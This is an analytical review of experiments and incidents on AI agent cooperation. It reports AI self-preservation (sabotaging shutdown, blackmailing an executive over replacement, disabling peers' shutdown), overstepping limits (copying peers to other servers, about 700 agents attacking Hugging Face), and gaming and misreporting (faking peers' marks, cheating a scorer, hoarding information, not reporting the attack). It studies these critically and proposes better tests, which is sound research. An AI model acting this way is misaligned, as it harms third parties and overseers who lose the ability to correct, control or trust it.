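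A model can also contribute a lot out of self-interest. Llama explained that one of its contributions would raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". But with all seven players in one group, a player gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributes. Llama might have hoped that the others would reward it as well, or it might have misunderstood the arithmetic. Models whose cooperation grew over time cited higher payoffs in about 85% of their explanations for their contributions. Most of those explanations also mentioned fostering cooperation, so we can't tell from them which motive mattered.

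### Withholding help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, April 2026) reports an experiment in which agents gain nothing by withholding information, unlike models that gain by keeping their tokens. Ten copies of one model work in a simulated company with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces, so it usually has to ask others for what it lacks. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece, and it keeps a copy. The instructions tell every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate.

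Simple scripted agents that always ask, share and submit completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Yadav and colleagues ran eight models five times each and compared their results with this figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of it, Claude Sonnet 4 65%, o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%.

A low score could mean that agents refuse to help or that they are bad at the work. To separate these explanations, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent every request an agent needed to make, so the agents mainly had to answer each other. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks.

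| Model | Normal game | Requests sent automatically | Requests answered automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared well when asked, but often failed to ask or submit, which suggests it lacked skill. By contrast, o3 did nearly perfect work when software did the sharing, but very little when sharing was up to the agents. Its private notes suggest that it withheld information on purpose. About 39% of them contained language about withholding or leverage, and one copy of o3 wrote that a piece of information would make "a great bargaining chip". When Yadav and colleagues added a small bonus for each piece an agent shared, o3's output almost tripled.

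Unwillingness can't be the whole explanation, though. When requests were automatic, o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it already had every piece. In one note, it wrote that it would wait before sending information "so I can retain what I need", although senders keep everything they send. Spelling out the best procedure step by step also raised its output by 83%. These results suggest confusion as well as hard bargaining.

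In the normal game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. Yet its output fell from 50% to 17% when software sent the requests. Yadav and colleagues count this as a failure to cooperate, but more complete requests shouldn't make a willing model uncooperative. It may have been unable to handle so many at once.

Agents in this experiment give nothing up by sharing and don't benefit from withholding. The experiment therefore tests whether they carry out an instruction to help, which isn't the same as being cooperative or self-seeking. It is still relevant to the claim that agents are inherently cooperative, because an agent that is unwilling to help when it gives nothing up is unlikely to help when it has to sacrifice something.

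### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Another approach is to accept that agents may pursue their own interests and change the rules so that cooperation serves those interests. In *CoopEval* (April 2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues compared ways of doing this. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o and a smaller Qwen model. The models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, in every combination of partners. Each model made more than 8,000 decisions.

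Without any changes to the rules, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. But Tewolde and colleagues had told every model to maximise its own points, and defecting is the correct way to do that in a single game. The result shows that the newer models can identify the best move and follow the instruction, but not what they would do without such an instruction.

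Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of rules. Two of these, contracts and mediators, are easiest to follow in their prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. Under a contract that makes any defector pay the other player 2 points, a player who defects against a cooperator ends up with 1 point instead of 3, so it does better to cooperate and get 2. Players can also let a mediator choose for them, and it cooperates only if both players use it. If one player refuses and defects, the mediator defects for the other, so the player who refused gets 1 point instead of 2.

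The table gives the average result on a scale where 0 is what the players would get if everyone defected and 1 is what they would get if everyone cooperated.

| Rules | Average result |
|---|---|
| A single game | 0.07 |
| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's and its past partners' behaviour | 0.23 |
| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's behaviour only | 0.32 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 |
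| A mediator | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

In theory, cooperation can be stable under all of these rules except the single game, so the differences in results between the rules come partly from how well the models used them. The models used reputation badly. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, which would discourage anyone from building a good reputation.

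Under the rules that worked best, the models most often justified their choices by their own interests and by what rational players would do. This finding is useful for designing marketplaces for AI agents, because it means that good rules can work even if the agents are selfish. But we can learn little from it about whether they are selfish, since the first purchasing agent would also sign and keep a contract that made cheating unprofitable.

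Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. In the single games, this drove out the more cooperative models and reduced the average from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it raised the average to at least 0.99. Hendrycks expects selection among AI systems to favour selfish ones, while Vallstrom expects it to favour cooperative ones. In this simulation, selection among the same six models produced either result, depending on the rules.

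### Copies, forks and strangers

By October 2026, researchers had tested considerably newer models. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) studied GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 to find out why agents help each other. This question had become pressing after agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed to sacrifice their own success for the group's. An agent might help because it cares about its partner or because it expects something in return, and the two motives often lead to the same behaviour.

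In Perrault and Wilder's simulation, each model earns credits by doing tasks and pays 10 credits a round for its upkeep. If its balance falls below zero, it is shut down for good. The model chooses between packages that give different amounts to itself and to a partner. The researchers varied how they described the partner and whether anyone would learn the model's choice. In the basic version, the partner never finds out, so the model can be selfish without damaging its reputation.

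GPT-5.6 Sol valued a credit for its partner as highly as one for itself if the partner was its own "continuation", a "fork" of it, or a model with similar goals. It valued other partners' credits less. It usually accepted its own shutdown if that would give its continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork, even though Perrault and Wilder's descriptions of the two differed only in the word "continuation" or "fork". Sol gave other models more when the choices were public, which suggests that part of its generosity was meant to improve its reputation. GLM 5.3 behaved much the same way.

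Claude Fable 5.1 was far more generous. It valued nearly every partner's credits as highly as its own and would accept shutdown to keep a partner running. Whether anyone would know made little difference. The main exception was a partner that spent its spare credits on video games. Fable also began to favour its own copies when it was told that the game was an evaluation, repeated many times, in which only a model's average credits counted.

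One choice comes closer than the public goods games to testing whether a model will take from others. The model could gain 100 credits by letting its partner be shut down. Fable generally refused. Sol accepted less than half the time with most partners, but usually accepted when the partner was its own continuation or a different model with similar capabilities. Sol may have treated the shutdown of a continuation as no loss because Sol itself would continue, but that wouldn't explain why it usually accepted the other model's shutdown.

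Perrault and Wilder recognise that a model may not want credits the way a person wants money, so they also let models trade away tasks the models preferred. These tasks are less useful than credits for getting other things. They still warn that changing the framing or the suggested role can greatly change these models' behaviour, and they present the results mainly as a demonstration of their methods.

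### A checklist for behavioural evidence

These experiments differ so much that a single percentage from any of them is easy to misread. Five questions help to judge whether a result bears on an inherent tendency:

1. Did anyone tell the agent to maximise its own payoff, or the group's?
2. Did cooperating cost the agent anything, and could it safely have taken more?
3. Does the result survive new wording, a new partner or different training?
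4. Could the model have recognised the game from its training text, or realised that it was in a test?
5. Could a lack of skill explain the result?

An obedient agent will look selfish if it is told to act selfishly. A researcher could separate obedience from other dispositions by running the same game three times, first telling the model to maximise its own points, then telling it to maximise the group's, and then giving it no instruction about what to maximise. If the model defects in the first version and cooperates in the second, that is mainly evidence that it follows instructions. The third version gives better evidence of the default behaviour that its training produced.

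Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reworded their game as a community project in which neighbours decide how much to invest, but kept the payoffs the same. Llama still contributed 94%, while o1-mini free-rode in 46% of rounds, down from 69%. This was a single run, and o1-mini was still much less cooperative than Llama. But if o1-mini's free-riding came from a deep disposition, a change of wording shouldn't have removed about a third of it.

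Results for the same model can also differ between studies. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23 of Li and Shirado's 100 single games but gave 72% of its tokens in the game with repeated rounds and rewards, so either figure alone would be misleading. Models that reason before answering also differ from one another. o1 cooperated in 16 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 96. If reasoning ability itself determined how much a model cooperates, the results wouldn't depend so much on who trained it.

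Models may recognize the prisoner's dilemma, which is a problem because textbooks and websites explain the game and give the answer. Li and Shirado didn't tell their models that the game would be repeated, partly because the models might have read that cooperation is a good strategy in repeated games. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect that one reason may be how often the game appears in training text.

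One way to detect recitation is to change the numbers so that the well-known answer is wrong. If Li and Shirado's project multiplied contributions by five instead of two, each player would get back 125 points for every 100 it put in, so a selfish player who did the sum would contribute. If a model still answered that free-riding is optimal, it would be repeating its training data, and its answer in the original game would be poor evidence that it was selfish.

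A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. In the basic version of Perrault and Wilder's game, 19% of GLM 5.3's responses referred to a test or simulation. Even when the prompt said that the game was an evaluation, only 46% did, so a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

Lack of skill can make a model look more cooperative as well as less. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, GPT-4o sometimes worked out which move was best for it and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable", so some of its apparent generosity was closer to random choice. A short quiz on the payoffs before the game would help show when a model knowingly gives up points, for example by contributing after correctly answering that this will lose it 50 points.

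### Are smarter models more selfish?

Li and Shirado provide the best evidence for the popular conclusion that advanced AI agents are self-seeking. Adding reasoning reduced giving in all four model families and all three cooperation games they tested, and also within a single model when they varied only the number of reasoning steps. They had not told the models to be selfish. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used a different game, also without setting a goal, and found widespread free-riding in several reasoning models. Yadav and colleagues then found that o3 hoarded information it could have shared without losing anything, against explicit instructions.

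Li and Shirado offer a plausible explanation. They suggest that training with human feedback teaches models a habit of generosity, while reasoning techniques come partly from work on games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. A model that reasons before acting may then treat every game as something to win. If developers keep improving models in this way, the problem could grow as models become more capable, and agents that trade and negotiate for people might do a lot of damage.

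But the evidence doesn't show that greater ability makes models selfish in general. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating when it reasoned, and o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings. Yadav and colleagues compared eight models' results with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found a correlation of only 0.16. With so few models, a standard calculation puts the true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8, so the data can't rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

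The more recent results don't support the conclusion that capability makes models selfish either. Tewolde and colleagues found that new models without reasoning also defected, so reasoning at the time of the decision can't be the whole cause. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. However, the instruction to maximise points could explain the defection by itself. If capability made models selfish, Claude Fable 5.1, one of the newest models in any of these studies, should have been among the most selfish, but it gave generously to partners who would never know.

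A defender of the self-seeking view could reply that Fable's developer trained it to be generous, and that the pressure towards selfishness remains. That may be true, but it is a claim about how models behave by default, so the defender would have to specify which training counts as the baseline and show that models trained that way become more selfish as they become more capable.

The evidence supports only the conclusion that, in early 2025, reasoning made several families of models less willing to give up points in short games, by amounts that varied greatly between developers. This counts against the idea that intelligence automatically brings cooperation, since some of the more capable models cooperated less. But it gives little support to the claim that advanced agents are inherently self-seeking, because most of the games tested only whether models would share, and some capable models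 did share.

Even this conclusion may not carry over to advanced agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which helped fund Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' work, warns that toy games reveal little about such agents. To exploit a supplier, a purchasing agent would have to notice for itself that the supplier is vulnerable, work out how to take advantage, and carry out a plan over several months. A model in a public goods game only reads a page of rules and picks option A or B. Its choice can show how it handles a clearly described dilemma, but not whether it would look for such situations on its own.

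Perrault and Wilder expect such experiments to become more informative. Developers have reasons to give future agents steadier dispositions, because an agent that changes its behaviour in response to a word in the prompt is poorly suited to long-term work. From a steady agent's choices in one setting, researchers could learn more about its choices in another, but also more about how its developer trained it. They would therefore still have to compare equally capable agents with different training before calling any of those dispositions inherent.

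## Reading tests and incidents of self-preservation and collusion

Some researchers give models files, tools and a job to do, rather than a game to play, and watch whether they interfere with a shutdown that nobody asked them to prevent. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked another company's computers, which nobody had planned as part of a test. Such evidence is closer to the conduct people worry about than evidence from games, but the cause of the behavior is often harder to identify.

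### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It could accept the shutdown or sabotage it and carry on. In the main version of the test, Palisade instructed the model to allow the shutdown.

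TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports early results from Palisade's shutdown tests. OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI allowed it every time. When Palisade removed the instruction to allow shutdown, o3 sabotaged it in 79 runs instead of 7.

The smallest of these differences means little. A model that sabotages 3% of shutdowns has about a 5% chance of complying in all 100 runs, so o4-mini may be no different from the models that always complied. The jump from 7 to 79 is far too large to be chance, but it leaves open whether o3 wanted to survive.

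Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explained the models' resistance to shutdown better than self-preservation did, according to a summary by BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same kind of test and found that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. It often suspected that the situation was a puzzle and that getting past the shutdown was part of the solution. Once the instructions made clear that complying with a shutdown took priority, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting.

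The DeepMind team also asked models to shut down only after they had finished the problems, and the models always complied. An agent that wanted to keep running for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist then as before. The result therefore favours the second explanation, that the models only wanted to finish, although it can't rule out a weak wish to survive that a clear instruction overrides.

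A defender of the self-seeking view could answer that a model resisting shutdown to finish its job is what instrumental convergence predicts, and that Russell's coffee robot has no survival instinct either. That is right, and it makes the DeepMind explanation less reassuring than it sounds. Developers can add an instruction about shutdown, but they can't add one for every other harmful act that might help a model finish its work. Still, these models could understand that a shutdown would interrupt them, and they allowed it when given clearer instructions, so understanding that survival is useful wasn't enough to make them resist.

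### Facing replacement

In a 2025 test by Anthropic, a model working for a fictional company learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the replacement.

In one version of the test, Anthropic gave the model no explicit goal and told it that its replacement would have the same goals. Most models still resorted to blackmail. This counts against the view that they did so only to finish a task, since they had no particular task to finish and the new model would carry on the same work.

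In their written reasoning, some models doubted that the replacement really shared their goals, as Omohundro would expect. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it. A few simply asserted that self-preservation mattered. Anthropic suspected that the blackmail came from a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the scenario, but couldn't tell how much each contributed.

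Later results point the other way. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that a Google DeepMind team traced earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage largely to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without that language, the risk fell to almost nothing, and the team noted that companies' real prompts almost never include it.

The two findings are hard to reconcile fully, because Anthropic saw blackmail even without an explicit goal. The teams may have used different models, or their scenarios may have differed in other ways. Developers have also had time to train newer models on situations like this one, and a model that has learned not to blackmail an executive in a well-known test might still misbehave in an unfamiliar one. A blackmail rate therefore describes one model in one scenario and can't be treated as the strength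 of a drive the model has in every situation.

### Protecting another model

In spring 2026, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, led by Dawn Song, reported that models also protect each other. Fortune (2026) described their study as a working paper, and it later appeared as *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The first version covered seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, and the conference version added Claude Opus 4.5.

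The researchers gave each model a job at a fictional AI company, such as grading another model's work or managing the files that contained the other model. If the tested model did the job faithfully, the company would shut the other model down. Nobody asked the tested model to prevent the shutdown. It came across documents that described the other model and how the two had got on.

Every model interfered at least some of the time. Some inflated their peer's marks, disabled its shutdown or copied it to another server. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled its peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials when the two had worked well together, and Gemini 3 Pro copied its peer to another server in up to 97%. An "up to" figure is the highest rate across conditions, which can be well above the average. For example, a model that does something in 97%, 20% and 3% of trials under three conditions does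 it "up to 97%" of the time, but 40% of the time on average.

The clearest comparison comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which disabled its own shutdown in 1% of trials when it had no peer and in 31% when it had one. A fixed drive to survive can't alone explain this difference. Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning included one possible reason, that its peer would "lose its partner".

Song told Kahn that her team's prompts didn't stress the importance of the task, so the DeepMind explanation for earlier blackmail doesn't directly apply. The study suggests the models might instead have been playing a role, repeating patterns from their training text or overgeneralizing what they had learned about avoiding harm. They might also really have wanted to preserve their peers. Her co-author Yujin Potter said the name "peer-preservation" was "describing the outcome, not claiming an intrinsic motive".

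Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* prefer simpler explanations. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai pointed out that the models learned from human writing and that people tend to protect each other. Others suggested the models may have recognised they were in a simulation. Kahn adds that the researchers also ran a test with software that companies use to build real agents, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the other model to another location. Using real software makes the result more realistic, but a model can still recognise that the story is made up.

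All seven models protected uncooperative peers to some degree, though much less than trusted ones. If they were only returning favours, they should have done nothing for the uncooperative peers. A broad reluctance to cause harm would explain why those peers got some protection, but not why trusted ones got more.

A further test is to put a person in the peer's place. Song said her team hadn't yet studied whether a model would sabotage a review to save a human employee from being sacked. If it did so just as readily, its behaviour would look more like a general reluctance to do harm than loyalty to other AI systems. Researchers could also replace the peer with an ordinary spreadsheet program. If the model protected that too, its behaviour would be hard to call solidarity.

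A single label also covers very different conduct. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the job openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. Gemini 3 Pro faked its peer's marks. Both were trying to keep a peer running, but a manager can overrule an open refusal right away and a deception only once someone notices it.

It is also doubtful that the models were cooperative under the working definition, because they apparently gave up nothing of their own to protect a peer. Instead, their employer went without the accurate review it had asked for. Perrault and Wilder's experiment is a better test of cooperation because keeping a partner alive required giving something up.

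Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* arranges findings like these in three stages, from a model protecting its own preferences, to blackmail, to protecting other models. Yang offers the stages as a way to organise the results. It would be a mistake to read them as the growth of one underlying drive, since wishing to save oneself can conflict with wishing to save somebody else.

### The attack on Hugging Face

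In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of problems in which an agent has to break into a program using a specified weakness. An agent that succeeds gets a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Many got problems that were impossible because the specified weakness didn't allow a break-in.

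METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main independent account of what followed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. On July 8, an agent working on an impossible problem started an unauthorised message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained private data.

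The agents were mostly trying to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any problem, but they believed an automated scorer would check whether they had got it honestly. They hoped Hugging Face's computers would hold clues about how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

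METR had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and tag their apparent motives. An agent could receive several tags.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
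| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Almost all the agents therefore had a reason related to their own scores, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. This makes the attack look more like joint cheating than altruism. Yet METR noticed no agents deliberately free-riding, and most shared what they found even when they got nothing for it.

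Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. When one agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, a second agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. The agents sometimes held back for the sake of outsiders, but this rarely had much effect. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

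### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own problem. For example, an agent had to finish its run to learn how the scorer behaved, and after that it could no longer use anything the others learned. Organisers on the board looked for volunteers, especially agents nearly out of time.

Whether this was a sacrifice depends on what the agent thought it was giving up. Agents that had already seen a dishonestly obtained flag called themselves "poisoned" and believed the scorer would probably fail them anyway. One poisoned agent had plenty of time left and hesitated to end its run, but others pressed it to go ahead. It concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

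Suppose a poisoned agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected passes to gain the others 3. The experiment would be worthwhile even if the agent cared only a hundredth as much about another agent's pass as about its own. An agent with a 60% chance of passing would have to care at least a fifth as much.

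An agent called 49903 seems to have made a comparison of this kind. It had proposed leaving behind a script that would report on the scorer, which would help only the agents that came after it. When its own turn came, it estimated that a more ambitious version carried a considerable risk of failing its problem and would add little to what was already on the board, so it deleted the script. Helping others when the risk to oneself is small and stopping when the risk grows is fairly common among people, and it is much weaker than a general willingness to sacrifice oneself.

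### What the investigation could not establish

About 95% of the 700 attackers were copies of an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so they are not 700 separate pieces of evidence about AI agents. They also read each other's messages, so once a few had joined the attack, the others were no longer deciding independently. The incident is strong evidence about how these two models behaved together, but much weaker evidence about advanced agents in general.

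The figures also leave out most of the agents OpenAI launched. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 on the board would be 6% of them. Others may never have found the board, or may have found it and left without a trace, so we can't infer from the incident how often an agent that discovers such a board will join in.

METR had only six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. METR found that Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Sol was also one of the models being investigated, and METR couldn't rule out that Sol had misled it. METR didn't have time to check the tags for agents' motives in detail. The records were missing a small part of the agents' activity, and at least 96 transcripts contained output that agents had faked, although every case METR noticed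 was an obvious small test.

OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. More seriously for our purposes, the agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, so METR describes the sacrifices in detail but can't explain them.

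### Four explanations of the sacrifices

One explanation is that the agents had learned a group goal. Some developers train several agents together and reward each one for the group's total success. Suppose five agents each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, so the expected total is 0.5 solutions. If one agent abandons its own problem and raises the other four's chances to 30% each, the expected total rises to 1.2. Helping would therefore benefit an agent rewarded for the total, even though it would hurt one rewarded only for its own solution. After enough training, an agent rewarded for the total might go on helping even when the agents no longer share a reward.

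There is some evidence for this. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes earlier cases of unauthorised collaboration during training to habits that spread from its training of agents in groups. But the public doesn't know exactly how OpenAI rewarded the main model, so we can't say whether that training ever favoured an agent giving up its own score.

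A second possibility is obedience. Agents on the board received requests and assignments from other agents, and METR thinks they may have taken these for instructions. One wrote that "we should obey collective" before agreeing to an experiment. On this account, the agent was obeying the wrong party and needn't have cared about the group at all. Obedience can't explain every case, since some agents volunteered for the first experiments without being told to and described what they were doing as altruistic.

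Besides group training, Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, suggests two other explanations, and he calls all three hypotheses. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports his idea that developers have trained models to be so agreeable that they give in to repeated pressure. The poisoned agent's hesitation fits this explanation well. He also suggests that models absorb examples of solidarity and self-sacrifice from human writing and may imitate them when they are in a group.

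Several of them could be true at once. An agent might have learned about solidarity from novels, acquired a habit of teamwork in training and then given in to an insistent organiser. But they make different predictions about when an agent will sacrifice more:

| Explanation | An agent should sacrifice more when... |
|---|---|
| A learned group goal | the group has more to gain |
| Obedience | an agent that seems to be in charge gives the order |
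| Agreeableness | others keep urging it, even if the plan is poor |
| Patterns from human text | the situation resembles a story about comrades |

Researchers could test these predictions one at a time. They could offer an agent the same experiment with a benefit to 3 others or to 300, and with or without an order to carry it out. Obedience would be the better explanation if the agent accepted useless orders as readily as useful ones, while a group goal would be the better explanation if it volunteered only when the benefit was large. Researchers could also keep the benefits the same but describe the other agents as teammates or as numbered processes, to see how much the description affects the agent's choice.

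The July records don't allow such a clean comparison, because organisers pressed agents hardest to do what they thought would help the group most. An agent that agreed may have been responding to the pressure, to the expected benefit or to both.

### Cooperative with whom?

The agents look cooperative in their sacrifices and self-seeking in their attack. Both descriptions are partly accurate, because they concern how the agents treated different parties.

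| Party | What the agents did | Label for that relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents on the board | Shared discoveries and sometimes risked their own scores | Cooperative, where helping cost them something |
| Hugging Face | Broke in and took private data to help themselves and each other | Self-seeking |
| OpenAI | Tried to cheat on its test and didn't report the attack | Self-seeking |

An agent on the message board that ended its own run to help the others cheat gave up its own chance of success for its peers and harmed OpenAI by the same act. We can't judge whether that act was cooperative without saying with whom. The ring of purchasing agents raised the same problem, but its members all profited from holding prices down.

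Cooperation also made the harm greater. METR believes the agents reached some milestones together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said its models were now powerful, persistent and collaborative enough to break into other systems if safeguards were lacking. Because collaboration is part of that danger, more cooperative agents are not automatically safer.

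"Collusion" is a fair word for what happened if it means working together at other people's expense. If it also implies a plan to deceive people, the evidence is weaker. The agents often tried to fool the automated scorer and other automated checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from humans.

The incident is poor evidence for either universal claim, that capable agents cooperate with everyone or that they put their own goals first. The agents harmed Hugging Face for their group's benefit, but they also gave up a real chance of success for their peers. They look most like the kind of agent that is loyal to its allies and ruthless with strangers.

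### Telling a trained tendency from an inherent one

All four explanations of the sacrifices trace them to training or to pressure from other agents. If one or more of these explanations is right, the tendency isn't inherent. To test whether it is, researchers would have to change the training while keeping the agents' ability the same, which none of these studies did.

Researchers could start with three copies of one model and give each the same amount of practice on the same problems. They would reward the first for its own results, the second for its group's results and the third for beating the others. After checking that all three were equally capable, they would give each a problem it could still solve, a message board and an opportunity to help others by giving up its own chance of solving the problem. That chance should be real, because helping reveals little about an agent that expects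 to fail anyway.

If the agents trained for group results gave up their chance 40% of the time, and those trained for their own results did so 2% of the time, that would be strong evidence that the reward caused the difference. If all three did so 40% of the time, the reward wouldn't be the cause, but we still couldn't call the tendency inherent, because all three learned from the same human writing. The next step would be to repeat the experiment with models trained on very different data.

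The same method would work for self-preservation. Researchers could train equally capable models with and without strong rewards for finishing tasks, then threaten to shut them down before and after they finished a task. They could also let a model verify that its replacement shared its goals, which would remove one of the reasons models gave in Anthropic's test. Resistance that persisted through all these changes would be much better evidence of a wish to survive than a high rate of resistance in a single scenario.

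If a tendency appeared after every kind of training researchers tried, they could reasonably consider it a strong default, but they still couldn't be sure it was inherent.

Nobody is likely to run this experiment on the main model from the July incident. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to researchers. But METR learned that agents had been using improvised message boards during training since at least May. If OpenAI kept detailed records from those months, it could check whether agents began making sacrifices before or after the company started rewarding them as a group.
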